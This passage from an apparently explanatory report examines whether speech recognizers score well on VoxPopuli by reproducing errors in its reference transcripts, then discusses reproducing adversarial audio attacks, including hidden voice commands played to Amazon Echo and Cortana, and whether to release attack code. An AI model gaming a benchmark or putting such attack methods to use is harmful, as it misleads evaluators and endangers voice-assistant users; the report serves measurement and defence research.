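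They also collected real Parliament recordings from June 2026, after every model's training had ended, using VoxPopuli's original procedure. The new references contained the same kinds of errors. They ran two further tests on VoxPopuli clips. In one, they cut each clip to a short window around the error, and in the other, they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end. The table shows the share of reference errors each recognizer reproduced.

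| Recognizer | VoxPopuli | Short window | Conversation added | Fresh recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% | 12% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% | 15% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 | 21% | 12% | 20% | 12% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | 21% | 12% | 3% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 9% | 9% | 4% | 9% |
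| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Voxtral Mini | 4% | 5% | 3% | 13% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 7% |

On VoxPopuli, the top six recognizers reproduced an average of 22% of the errors in the reference transcripts, and the other five reproduced 5%. On the fresh recordings, the averages were 14% and 11%. Most of the difference between the groups is therefore specific to VoxPopuli. Some agreement with a wrong reference is normal, since the recognizers also reproduced errors in the fresh transcripts, which none of them could have learned. For some of the flagged errors, the audio may support either version.

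Random noise at an SNR of 10 dB sharply lowered the rate for three of the top six models: Canary-Qwen fell from 22% to 3%, Parakeet from 17% to 4%, and Higgs Audio from 20% to 7%. Cohere Transcribe stayed at 29% with noise and dropped only to 26% with room echo. Granite and Phi-4 also kept the behavior under both conditions. The models evidently rely on different features of the recordings.

The researchers could also reduce this behavior in some models by altering their internal values. They calculated how one layer's values differed when VoxPopuli audio, rather than audiobook speech, followed a clip. Removing this difference from Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet cut the rate of reproduced errors by 82% to 92%. The models' WER rose against the original references but fell by 25% to 40% against corrected transcripts.

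### From reproduced errors to overstated ability

The argument that public scores overstate ability has four premises:

1. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many errors.
2. The recognizers with the best VoxPopuli scores reproduce these errors more often than the others.
3. They do so because of features of the benchmark's recordings, not because the audio supports the wrong words.
4. Reproducing the errors lowers the measured WER without making transcription more accurate elsewhere.

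Human corrections support the claim about errors, and the probe with wrong references supports the link with good scores. The tests with changed voices and added conversation are good evidence that most of the six models depend on the benchmark's recordings. The last premise nearly follows from the definition of WER, and the experiment on the models' internal values adds direct evidence for three of the models.

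If 3% of VoxPopuli's reference words are wrong, a recognizer that reproduces 30% of the errors has a WER about 0.8 points lower than an equally good one that reproduces 2%. VoxPopuli is one of eight equally weighted sets, so this lowers the leaderboard average by about 0.1 points. This rough estimate leaves out any similar gains on the other seven sets. In March 2026, first place (5.42%) and third place (5.52%) were 0.1 points apart. Cohere used its first place to promote Transcribe when it released the model.

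VoxPopuli scores overstate the tuned recognizers' accuracy only relative to that of other recognizers. Reference errors raise the measured WER of nearly every recognizer, so a VoxPopuli score usually understates how accurately a recognizer transcribes those speeches. The errors raise the tuned recognizers' WER less. This does not show that the tuned recognizers are worse than the others on ordinary speech, since they usually transcribed the same sentences faithfully in an unfamiliar voice.

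One objection is that models can legitimately use context, as people do when they decide what to write. A parliamentary reporter, for example, may leave out courtesies on purpose, and Lebryk and colleagues accept that speaker and setting can properly affect a transcript. But a model following a rule for parliamentary speech should apply it equally to old recordings and to those from June 2026. This explanation fits Phi-4, whose rate is 19% on both sets, but not Cohere Transcribe, whose rate fell from 30% on the old recordings to 12% on the new ones.

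Contamination through shared speakers doesn't seem to explain the results either. The six recognizers reproduced 22% of errors for test speakers who also appear in the training part and 26% for those who don't. Tuning remains a possible explanation. It is unclear why the recognizers seem to treat VoxPopuli speakers who aren't in the training part differently from new speakers. The models may be responding to something the old recordings share, such as microphones or compression, that the voice clones partly preserve.

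Nobody yet knows how the behavior arises in training. Developers may have chosen the model versions that scored best on the benchmark, or test data may have leaked. Lebryk and colleagues also point out that most of the six models were trained on less than a million hours of audio, compared with 40 million for Qwen3-ASR. VoxPopuli's official training split could have more influence in a smaller training set, so a model could learn its patterns even if its developers didn't intend to game the test. The scores are misleading whatever the cause, but only some of these causes would amount to cheating.

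### Why noisy copies inherit the faults

Tests such as Speech Robust Bench and Whisper-RIR-Mega alter LibriSpeech recordings but keep the original words, speakers and reference transcripts, so any errors in the transcripts and any overlap with a model's training data remain.

Reference errors largely cancel out in WER degradation for a recognizer that never reproduces them, because they add about the same amount to the clean and the noisy WER. They may not cancel out for a tuned recognizer. Canary-Qwen's rate of reproduced errors fell by 19 percentage points in noise. If 3% of reference words were wrong, this drop would add about 0.6 points to its WER degradation, even if the noise caused no transcription mistakes. Cohere Transcribe's rate did not change, so reference errors would add nothing to its degradation. It would therefore look more robust than Canary-Qwen partly because it kept reproducing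 the errors.

### Private, fresh and corrected tests

Keeping test recordings private makes it hard to train on them, but outsiders cannot listen to them to check for errors. Artificial Analysis and others found VoxPopuli's errors because the data are public. A similar error in a private set could remain for years, and only the set's owner could correct it. Artificial Analysis gives half the weight in its ranking to a private set of 469 clips that resemble requests to voice assistants, so readers have to trust the company's transcripts.

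Suppliers can have conflicts of interest too. A reader of Hugging Face's announcement pointed out that Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training data to developers. Hugging Face had asked both companies not to sell the test recordings, but it concedes that similar data could still give a customer an advantage. To limit that advantage, it uses two suppliers and weights them equally. The recordings also can't be kept fully secret from commercial services, because a tester has to send the recordings to those services to get transcripts.

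Fresh recordings don't have to stay secret. Lebryk and colleagues used European Parliament sessions and 14 new audiobook readers, and another team could follow the same procedure next year. Because that team would get different speech, it could check the general finding, but it could check the exact figures only if the first team released its recordings. Released recordings could end up in the next models' training data. The method also depends on knowing when each model's training ended, and new reference transcripts from the same source need correcting too.

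Corrected transcripts are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the old and new versions with the audio. But correction takes judgment. Artificial Analysis removed unfinished words such as "evac-" from its references, and dropped a set of meeting recordings because correcting them would have required too many such decisions. Using a panel of recognizers to make corrections may also bias the references toward the way those recognizers transcribe speech. The people who corrected Switchboard could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but not the output of any recognizer.

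Correcting a benchmark's transcripts doesn't undo contamination, and developers can train on the new transcripts as well. But scoring the same output against the original and corrected transcripts is an easy way to check for tuning. When Artificial Analysis did this for VoxPopuli, Whisper large-v3's WER fell by 5.1 points, more than the average of 3.5. Google's Chirp 2 was the only recognizer whose WER rose, by 1.4 points. That would happen if Chirp 2 had learned VoxPopuli's errors, but confirming it would require testing on fresh Parliament recordings.

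## Reproducing published results

Anyone can download a public test set and score a recognizer on it again, but checking an attack takes more than the recordings. For example, Olivier and Raj (2022) reported 80% WER at 25 dB on LibriSpeech. To get this result, they built perturbations on one wav2vec 2.0 model, gave the altered recordings to a second one, and compared its transcripts with the speakers' words.

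### Three ways to check a result

Another team can reproduce this result by running Olivier and Raj's code on the same recordings and the same two models, and should get a WER of about 80%. To replicate it, the team would run a new experiment on the same question, perhaps with its own attack program and other audiobook recordings. A WER of 74% would count as a success, since the question is whether an attack built on one such model also works on the other. The finding generalizes if it also holds under different conditions, for example with telephone calls, Polish speech or recognizers of another design.

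*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions, which come from a 2019 report by the US National Academies. A result can pass one check and fail another. If a bug in the scoring script counted every error twice, rerunning it would reproduce the 80% exactly, and probably only a replication with a new script would expose the bug. If the original code disappeared, nobody could reproduce the result, but others could still replicate it. One failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, because the new recordings or models may differ in some way that matters.

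Readers of older papers need to check which definitions apply, because ACM, a professional association for computing, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020. Under its current rules, *Artifact Review and Badging*, replication requires artifacts (code, data and other digital material) that the second group developed completely independently. A team that wrote its own attack but downloaded the same two models would fit neither definition.

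*Towards a Unified Approach of Applied Replicability for Computer Security* (2025) proposes dividing an experiment into its problem, domain, method, data and analysis. A second team can keep or change each of these, which gives 32 combinations. A team that uses its own attack program, for example, would change the method and keep the rest. Reporting which parts changed tells readers more than saying only that the experiment was "replicated".

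Researchers also have to decide how close a new result must be to the published one to count as reproducing it. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues accepted results within 5% of the published figure, and in a later review they accepted 10%. If these are relative differences and the published figure is 80%, a second team would have to get between 76% and 84% by the first rule, or between 72% and 88% by the second.

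### What the second team needs

A result reported as "80% WER at 25 dB" leaves out which recognizer was attacked and which was used to build the perturbations. At the same limit, WER ranged from 14% to 121% across the seven pairs of models that Olivier and Raj tested. The table lists what the team would have to match to reproduce a result.

| Detail | In the 2022 test | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
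| Models | Built on a base model fine-tuned on 960 hours, tested on one fine-tuned on 100 hours | With a large model as the target, the WER was 46% |
| Decoding | No separate language model | A language model can repair some words and replace others |
| Recordings | LibriSpeech's clean test set | Harder speech starts with more errors |
| Attack | PGD, 100 steps, energy limit | A shorter search may do less damage |
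| SNR | A limit set separately for each recording | An average of 25 dB would allow louder perturbations on some recordings |
| Step size, random seed, software versions | Not in the paper | Each can change the perturbation |
| Scoring script | Not in the paper | Text normalization and averaging change the WER |

The team would have to look for the missing details in the released code, where they could also check for misprints such as the one in Olivier and Raj's SNR formula. Shah and colleagues print that formula correctly, but for their shared perturbation they apply it to the largest sample instead of the total energy. "25 dB" would therefore limit the total energy in one of their attacks and the peak in the other.

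The printed algorithm for the shared perturbation also has a comparison reversed. It adjusts the perturbation only while the transcript has already changed by more than the required amount. The search starts with no perturbation, so the transcript hasn't changed, and a team that implemented the steps literally would end with no perturbation. The software evidently works differently, since the attack raised error rates.

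Scoring rules can change the measured error rate even without an attack. Shah and colleagues lower-cased the text, removed punctuation and measured a WER of 3.9% for Whisper large-v2 on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings. Whisper's developers had reported 2.7% for a large model on the same recordings, using much fuller normalization rules. Other settings may have differed too, but the normalization rules probably explain most of the gap.

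### How often published code works

In a 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues tried to collect every paper that used machine learning and was published at four leading security conferences from 2013 to 2022. They found 744, of which about 60% came without code. They tried to run the code from the other 298, spending up to an hour on repairs and up to ten hours on training for each. The code failed to run for 56% of these papers. It ran and matched the published results for 59, which is 20% of the papers with code and about 8% of all the papers. Most of the remaining code ran but lacked settings or usable output.

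A specialist who needed the result would spend more than the hour allowed, so the 56% includes code that somebody could repair. Missing information is harder to replace. Of the 744 papers, 267 did not describe their models' settings at all, and only 17% of the artifacts included a trained model. Without that model, a second team has to train its own and will attack a slightly different system.

The same group's 11-year review, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,009 papers on all kinds of security from four other conferences. Of these, 579 came with artifacts, and 35% of the artifacts ran. Only 78 papers, or 3.9%, had code that ran and was designed to reproduce the published results. But between 2013 and 2023, the share of papers with code rose from 3% to 50%, and the share with code that ran rose from under 1% to 21%.

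Some conferences now have committees that test authors' code and award badges. At ACSAC, evaluators and authors spend a month exchanging corrections, and code that went through this process ran significantly more often than code that did not. At WiSec, which had no such exchange, the review found no clear difference between checked and unchecked code. The exchange may explain the improvement at ACSAC, but authors with tidy code are also more likely to volunteer for a check.

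A badge does not guarantee that the code will keep working. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 artifacts that had passed the strictest check at ACSAC or PETS, a privacy conference. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and 23 needed hardware or software that other researchers may not have. Of the remaining 62, they got 43 to run within an hour, with help from web searches and AI tools. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) adds that only 23 took less than ten minutes of active work, and that three had become unusable within four months of their evaluation. Mirkovic's team did not check whether the 43 still gave the published results.

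All three samples cover much more than speech, including work on malware, passwords and website cookies, and none of the studies counts speech attacks separately. Their percentages are therefore not estimates for attacks on speech recognizers. The 2025 review mentions one speech project, aaecaptcha, which generates audio puzzles meant to defeat recognizers. Olszewski and colleagues classed its code as designed for reproduction because it includes tests on several recognizers, but they don't report whether it ran. The closest count for speech attacks is in the 2020 survey, which lists both a generation time and a number of queries for only three of its 18 attacks.

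### Obstacles particular to speech attacks

A tester can add café noise to a recording once and use the file with every recognizer, but must compute an adversarial perturbation separately for each recognizer. At 100 steps per recording, attacking LibriSpeech's 2,620 clean test recordings at four strengths takes over a million steps, and each step requires more computation than an ordinary transcription. For this reason Shah and colleagues left the attacks out of their public data. The altered files would still be useful as evidence, because anyone could run the files made for Whisper through Whisper and measure both the errors and the perturbations without recomputing the attacks.

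TED-LIUM's licence forbids sharing altered copies, which kept Shah and colleagues from publishing their noisy versions. LibriSpeech's licence allows altered copies if they credit the source, and Common Voice has no such conditions. A team that wants the noisy TED talks has to make them again, and will get different audio if the program makes new random choices. A program can avoid this by setting the random seed for each recording from a fixed number and the recording's position in the list, as is done for *speech aug*, a collection of altered speech on Hugging Face. The noise added to a recording then doesn't depend on how many files the computer processes at once, but the team still needs the same noise files and software.

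Results from slow attacks are hard to reproduce when a paper doesn't identify the recordings used. Olivier and Raj ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on only 100 recordings, which took up to half a million steps per recognizer. The whole test set would have taken 13 million. Their paper doesn't identify the 100 recordings, so another team might pick different ones. If the true success rate is 66%, then 95% of the time the rates from two such samples will be within about 13 percentage points of each other. One team could get 60% and the other 72% although both did everything correctly. Publishing the list of recordings would remove this source of disagreement without extra computation.

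**Hardware and precision.** Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. In an attack that follows only the sign of the gradient, a tiny rounding error can reverse the direction in which a sample moves, and later steps build on the change.

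Copies of DeepSpeech trained with the same random seed still differed, and changing only the number format made many targeted adversarial examples fail. Such differences may largely cancel out in a WER averaged over thousands of recordings, but they matter more when an attack must produce one exact sentence to succeed. Shah and colleagues name the graphics processors they used (Nvidia V100s) but did not test whether others would change the results.

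When the audio is played through a loudspeaker, results also depend on the room and the equipment. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) altered the internal representation of text in a speech synthesizer to produce commands that recognizers can transcribe but most people can't understand. They played seven of these commands to an Amazon Echo and to Microsoft's Cortana. The table shows how many worked with one of their three loudspeakers.

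| Distance | Echo, bedroom | Cortana, bedroom | Echo, meeting room | Cortana, meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 50 cm | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 m | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At two metres, the same files played through the same loudspeaker worked on Cortana four times out of seven in the bedroom and never in the meeting room. Cheng, Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the meeting room echoes more. With so few commands, chance also plays a large part. For example, another loudspeaker in the bedroom got four commands through to the Echo from two metres but only two from 30 centimetres.

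The reported success rate also depends on the rule for counting a success. In the main test of voice assistants, a command counted if it worked at least once in ten plays. A command with a 20% chance of working on each play would pass that test 89% of the time. A second team that played each file once would report a far lower rate for an equally good attack.

A company can replace the recognizer behind a commercial service without telling anyone. According to Cheng, Wang and colleagues, "Devil's Whisper", a paper on attacking commercial voice services, reported that samples that had worked failed on later versions. The ALIF team collected between 50 and 100 working attack files for each of four services on 1 October 2022 and ran them again on 1 January 2023. All the files still worked on Amazon's service, 94% on Tencent's, 92% on Microsoft's and 74% on iFLYTEK's.

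Some files might have failed on a second try even if nothing had changed, because the team had kept only those that worked the first time. But three more tests in January gave exactly the same percentages, so the services' output probably wasn't random, and at least three of the services had probably changed since October. Cheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack withstands updates better than older ones do. They may be right, but they did not run an older attack on the same services over the same three months, and Amazon may not have updated its recognizer.

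Even excellent code can't restore an old version of a service. A study of website cookies won an award in 2022 for the quality of its artifacts, but when researchers reran part of it for the 2025 replicability paper, 15% of the web addresses no longer worked. Researchers who attack a commercial recognizer can at least publish the dates of their tests and the service's complete responses. They can also submit the same ordinary recordings each time. If the transcripts of these recordings also change, the service has changed, and a lower attack success rate is weak evidence against the original claim.

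### Shared code and data

Olivier and Raj released their software as robust_speech, a package built on the widely used speech toolkit SpeechBrain. It contains the attacks, the evaluation code and tools for training recognizers to withstand attacks. Teams that use it get the same versions of the attacks and set the SNR limit in the same way, which supplies several of the details listed in the table of missing details. They must still choose the number of steps and decide whether listeners would accept the result. The 2022 tests left out transducers because SpeechBrain had no pretrained ones at the time.

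Sharing code can also spread its flaws from one study to another. Speech Robust Bench uses robust_speech for both of its attacks, so its results are not an independent check on the package's attacks. If the package's PGD attack handles wav2vec 2.0's gradients poorly, both studies will overestimate the model's robustness. A replication with separately written code would be more informative than a third study with the same package.

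SpeechBrain's developers released version 1.0 in February 2024 (SpeechBrain's *Releases*, 2024). The attack package dates from 2022, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. A team that wants to reproduce the 2022 results should therefore start with the 2022 versions of both. It can store them in a container, a file that packages a program with the software it needs. To test new recognizers, the team may have to adapt the code.

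The Speech Robust Bench release includes scripts and most of the altered recordings, so different teams can test recognizers on identical noisy audio. The data don't standardize the adversarial attacks or the TED talks. In March 2025, the release's Hugging Face page, *speech_robust_bench_public*, listed about 280,000 recordings made from LibriSpeech's clean test set, roughly 107 versions of each original. It also had audiobooks in French and German, while the main results cover English and Spanish. The site's preview tool failed to display the four largest sets, though that doesn't mean the files were damaged. It is unclear whether the release is still maintained.

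Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", in which the published version of the code stays frozen and other researchers maintain linked copies that work on newer computers. This would suit robust_speech well, because researchers need the frozen copy to reproduce an old result and a maintained copy to test next year's recognizer fairly. Permanent storage would help too, since the 2025 review found 56 broken links to code, more than half of them in papers from the previous four years. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, now awards its badge for available artifacts only if authors deposit them in a permanent public archive (IEEE S&P's *Badges*).

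### Whether to release attack code

The argument for withholding attack code is that a working program lets people with little skill do what previously took an expert. Victims could be smart speaker owners or viewers of a video with false subtitles. Companies can't always fix the weakness quickly. The *Badges* page of secartifacts, a site with rules for checking security research, tells authors to make their artifacts available "unless doing so would endanger someone".

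IEEE S&P's *Evaluation* page gives the usual reason for releasing code, that research advances faster when people can use systems others have built. Releasing code also matters for measurement in particular, because when an attack fails, other researchers need the code to see whether the recognizer withstood it or the attack's search was poor. People who build defences also need strong attacks to test them against.

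Supporters of releasing code sometimes add that attackers could rebuild the program from the paper anyway. This is consistent with the complaint that scientists can't reproduce results without code, because an attacker needs only a version that works once, while a second research team needs the version that gives 80% at 25 dB. Withholding the code therefore hinders researchers more than skilled attackers, although it still stops unskilled ones.

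Delaying release would give companies time to respond, but ALIF's results suggest that they can't rely on ordinary updates to stop the attack. After three months, at least 74% of the files still worked on each service. Cheng, Wang and colleagues published their code, although they had designed the attack to target commercial products.

The risk depends on what researchers release. Evaluators most need code for white-box attacks on public models, and this code can't be used directly on a recognizer whose internals are secret, so publishing it is a sensible default. Publishing is less safe when a product is closely related to the public model, because an attack on the model may also work on the product. Finished audio files that trigger a named product are of little use for measuring other recognizers and could do harm immediately. It makes sense to withhold them until the supplier has fixed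 the problem, and meanwhile to let a committee check them privately.

Researchers who withhold something should at least explain why. Of the 269 papers in the 2023 study that did not make their data available, 243 gave no reason, so readers could not tell whether the data was withheld out of caution or neglect.
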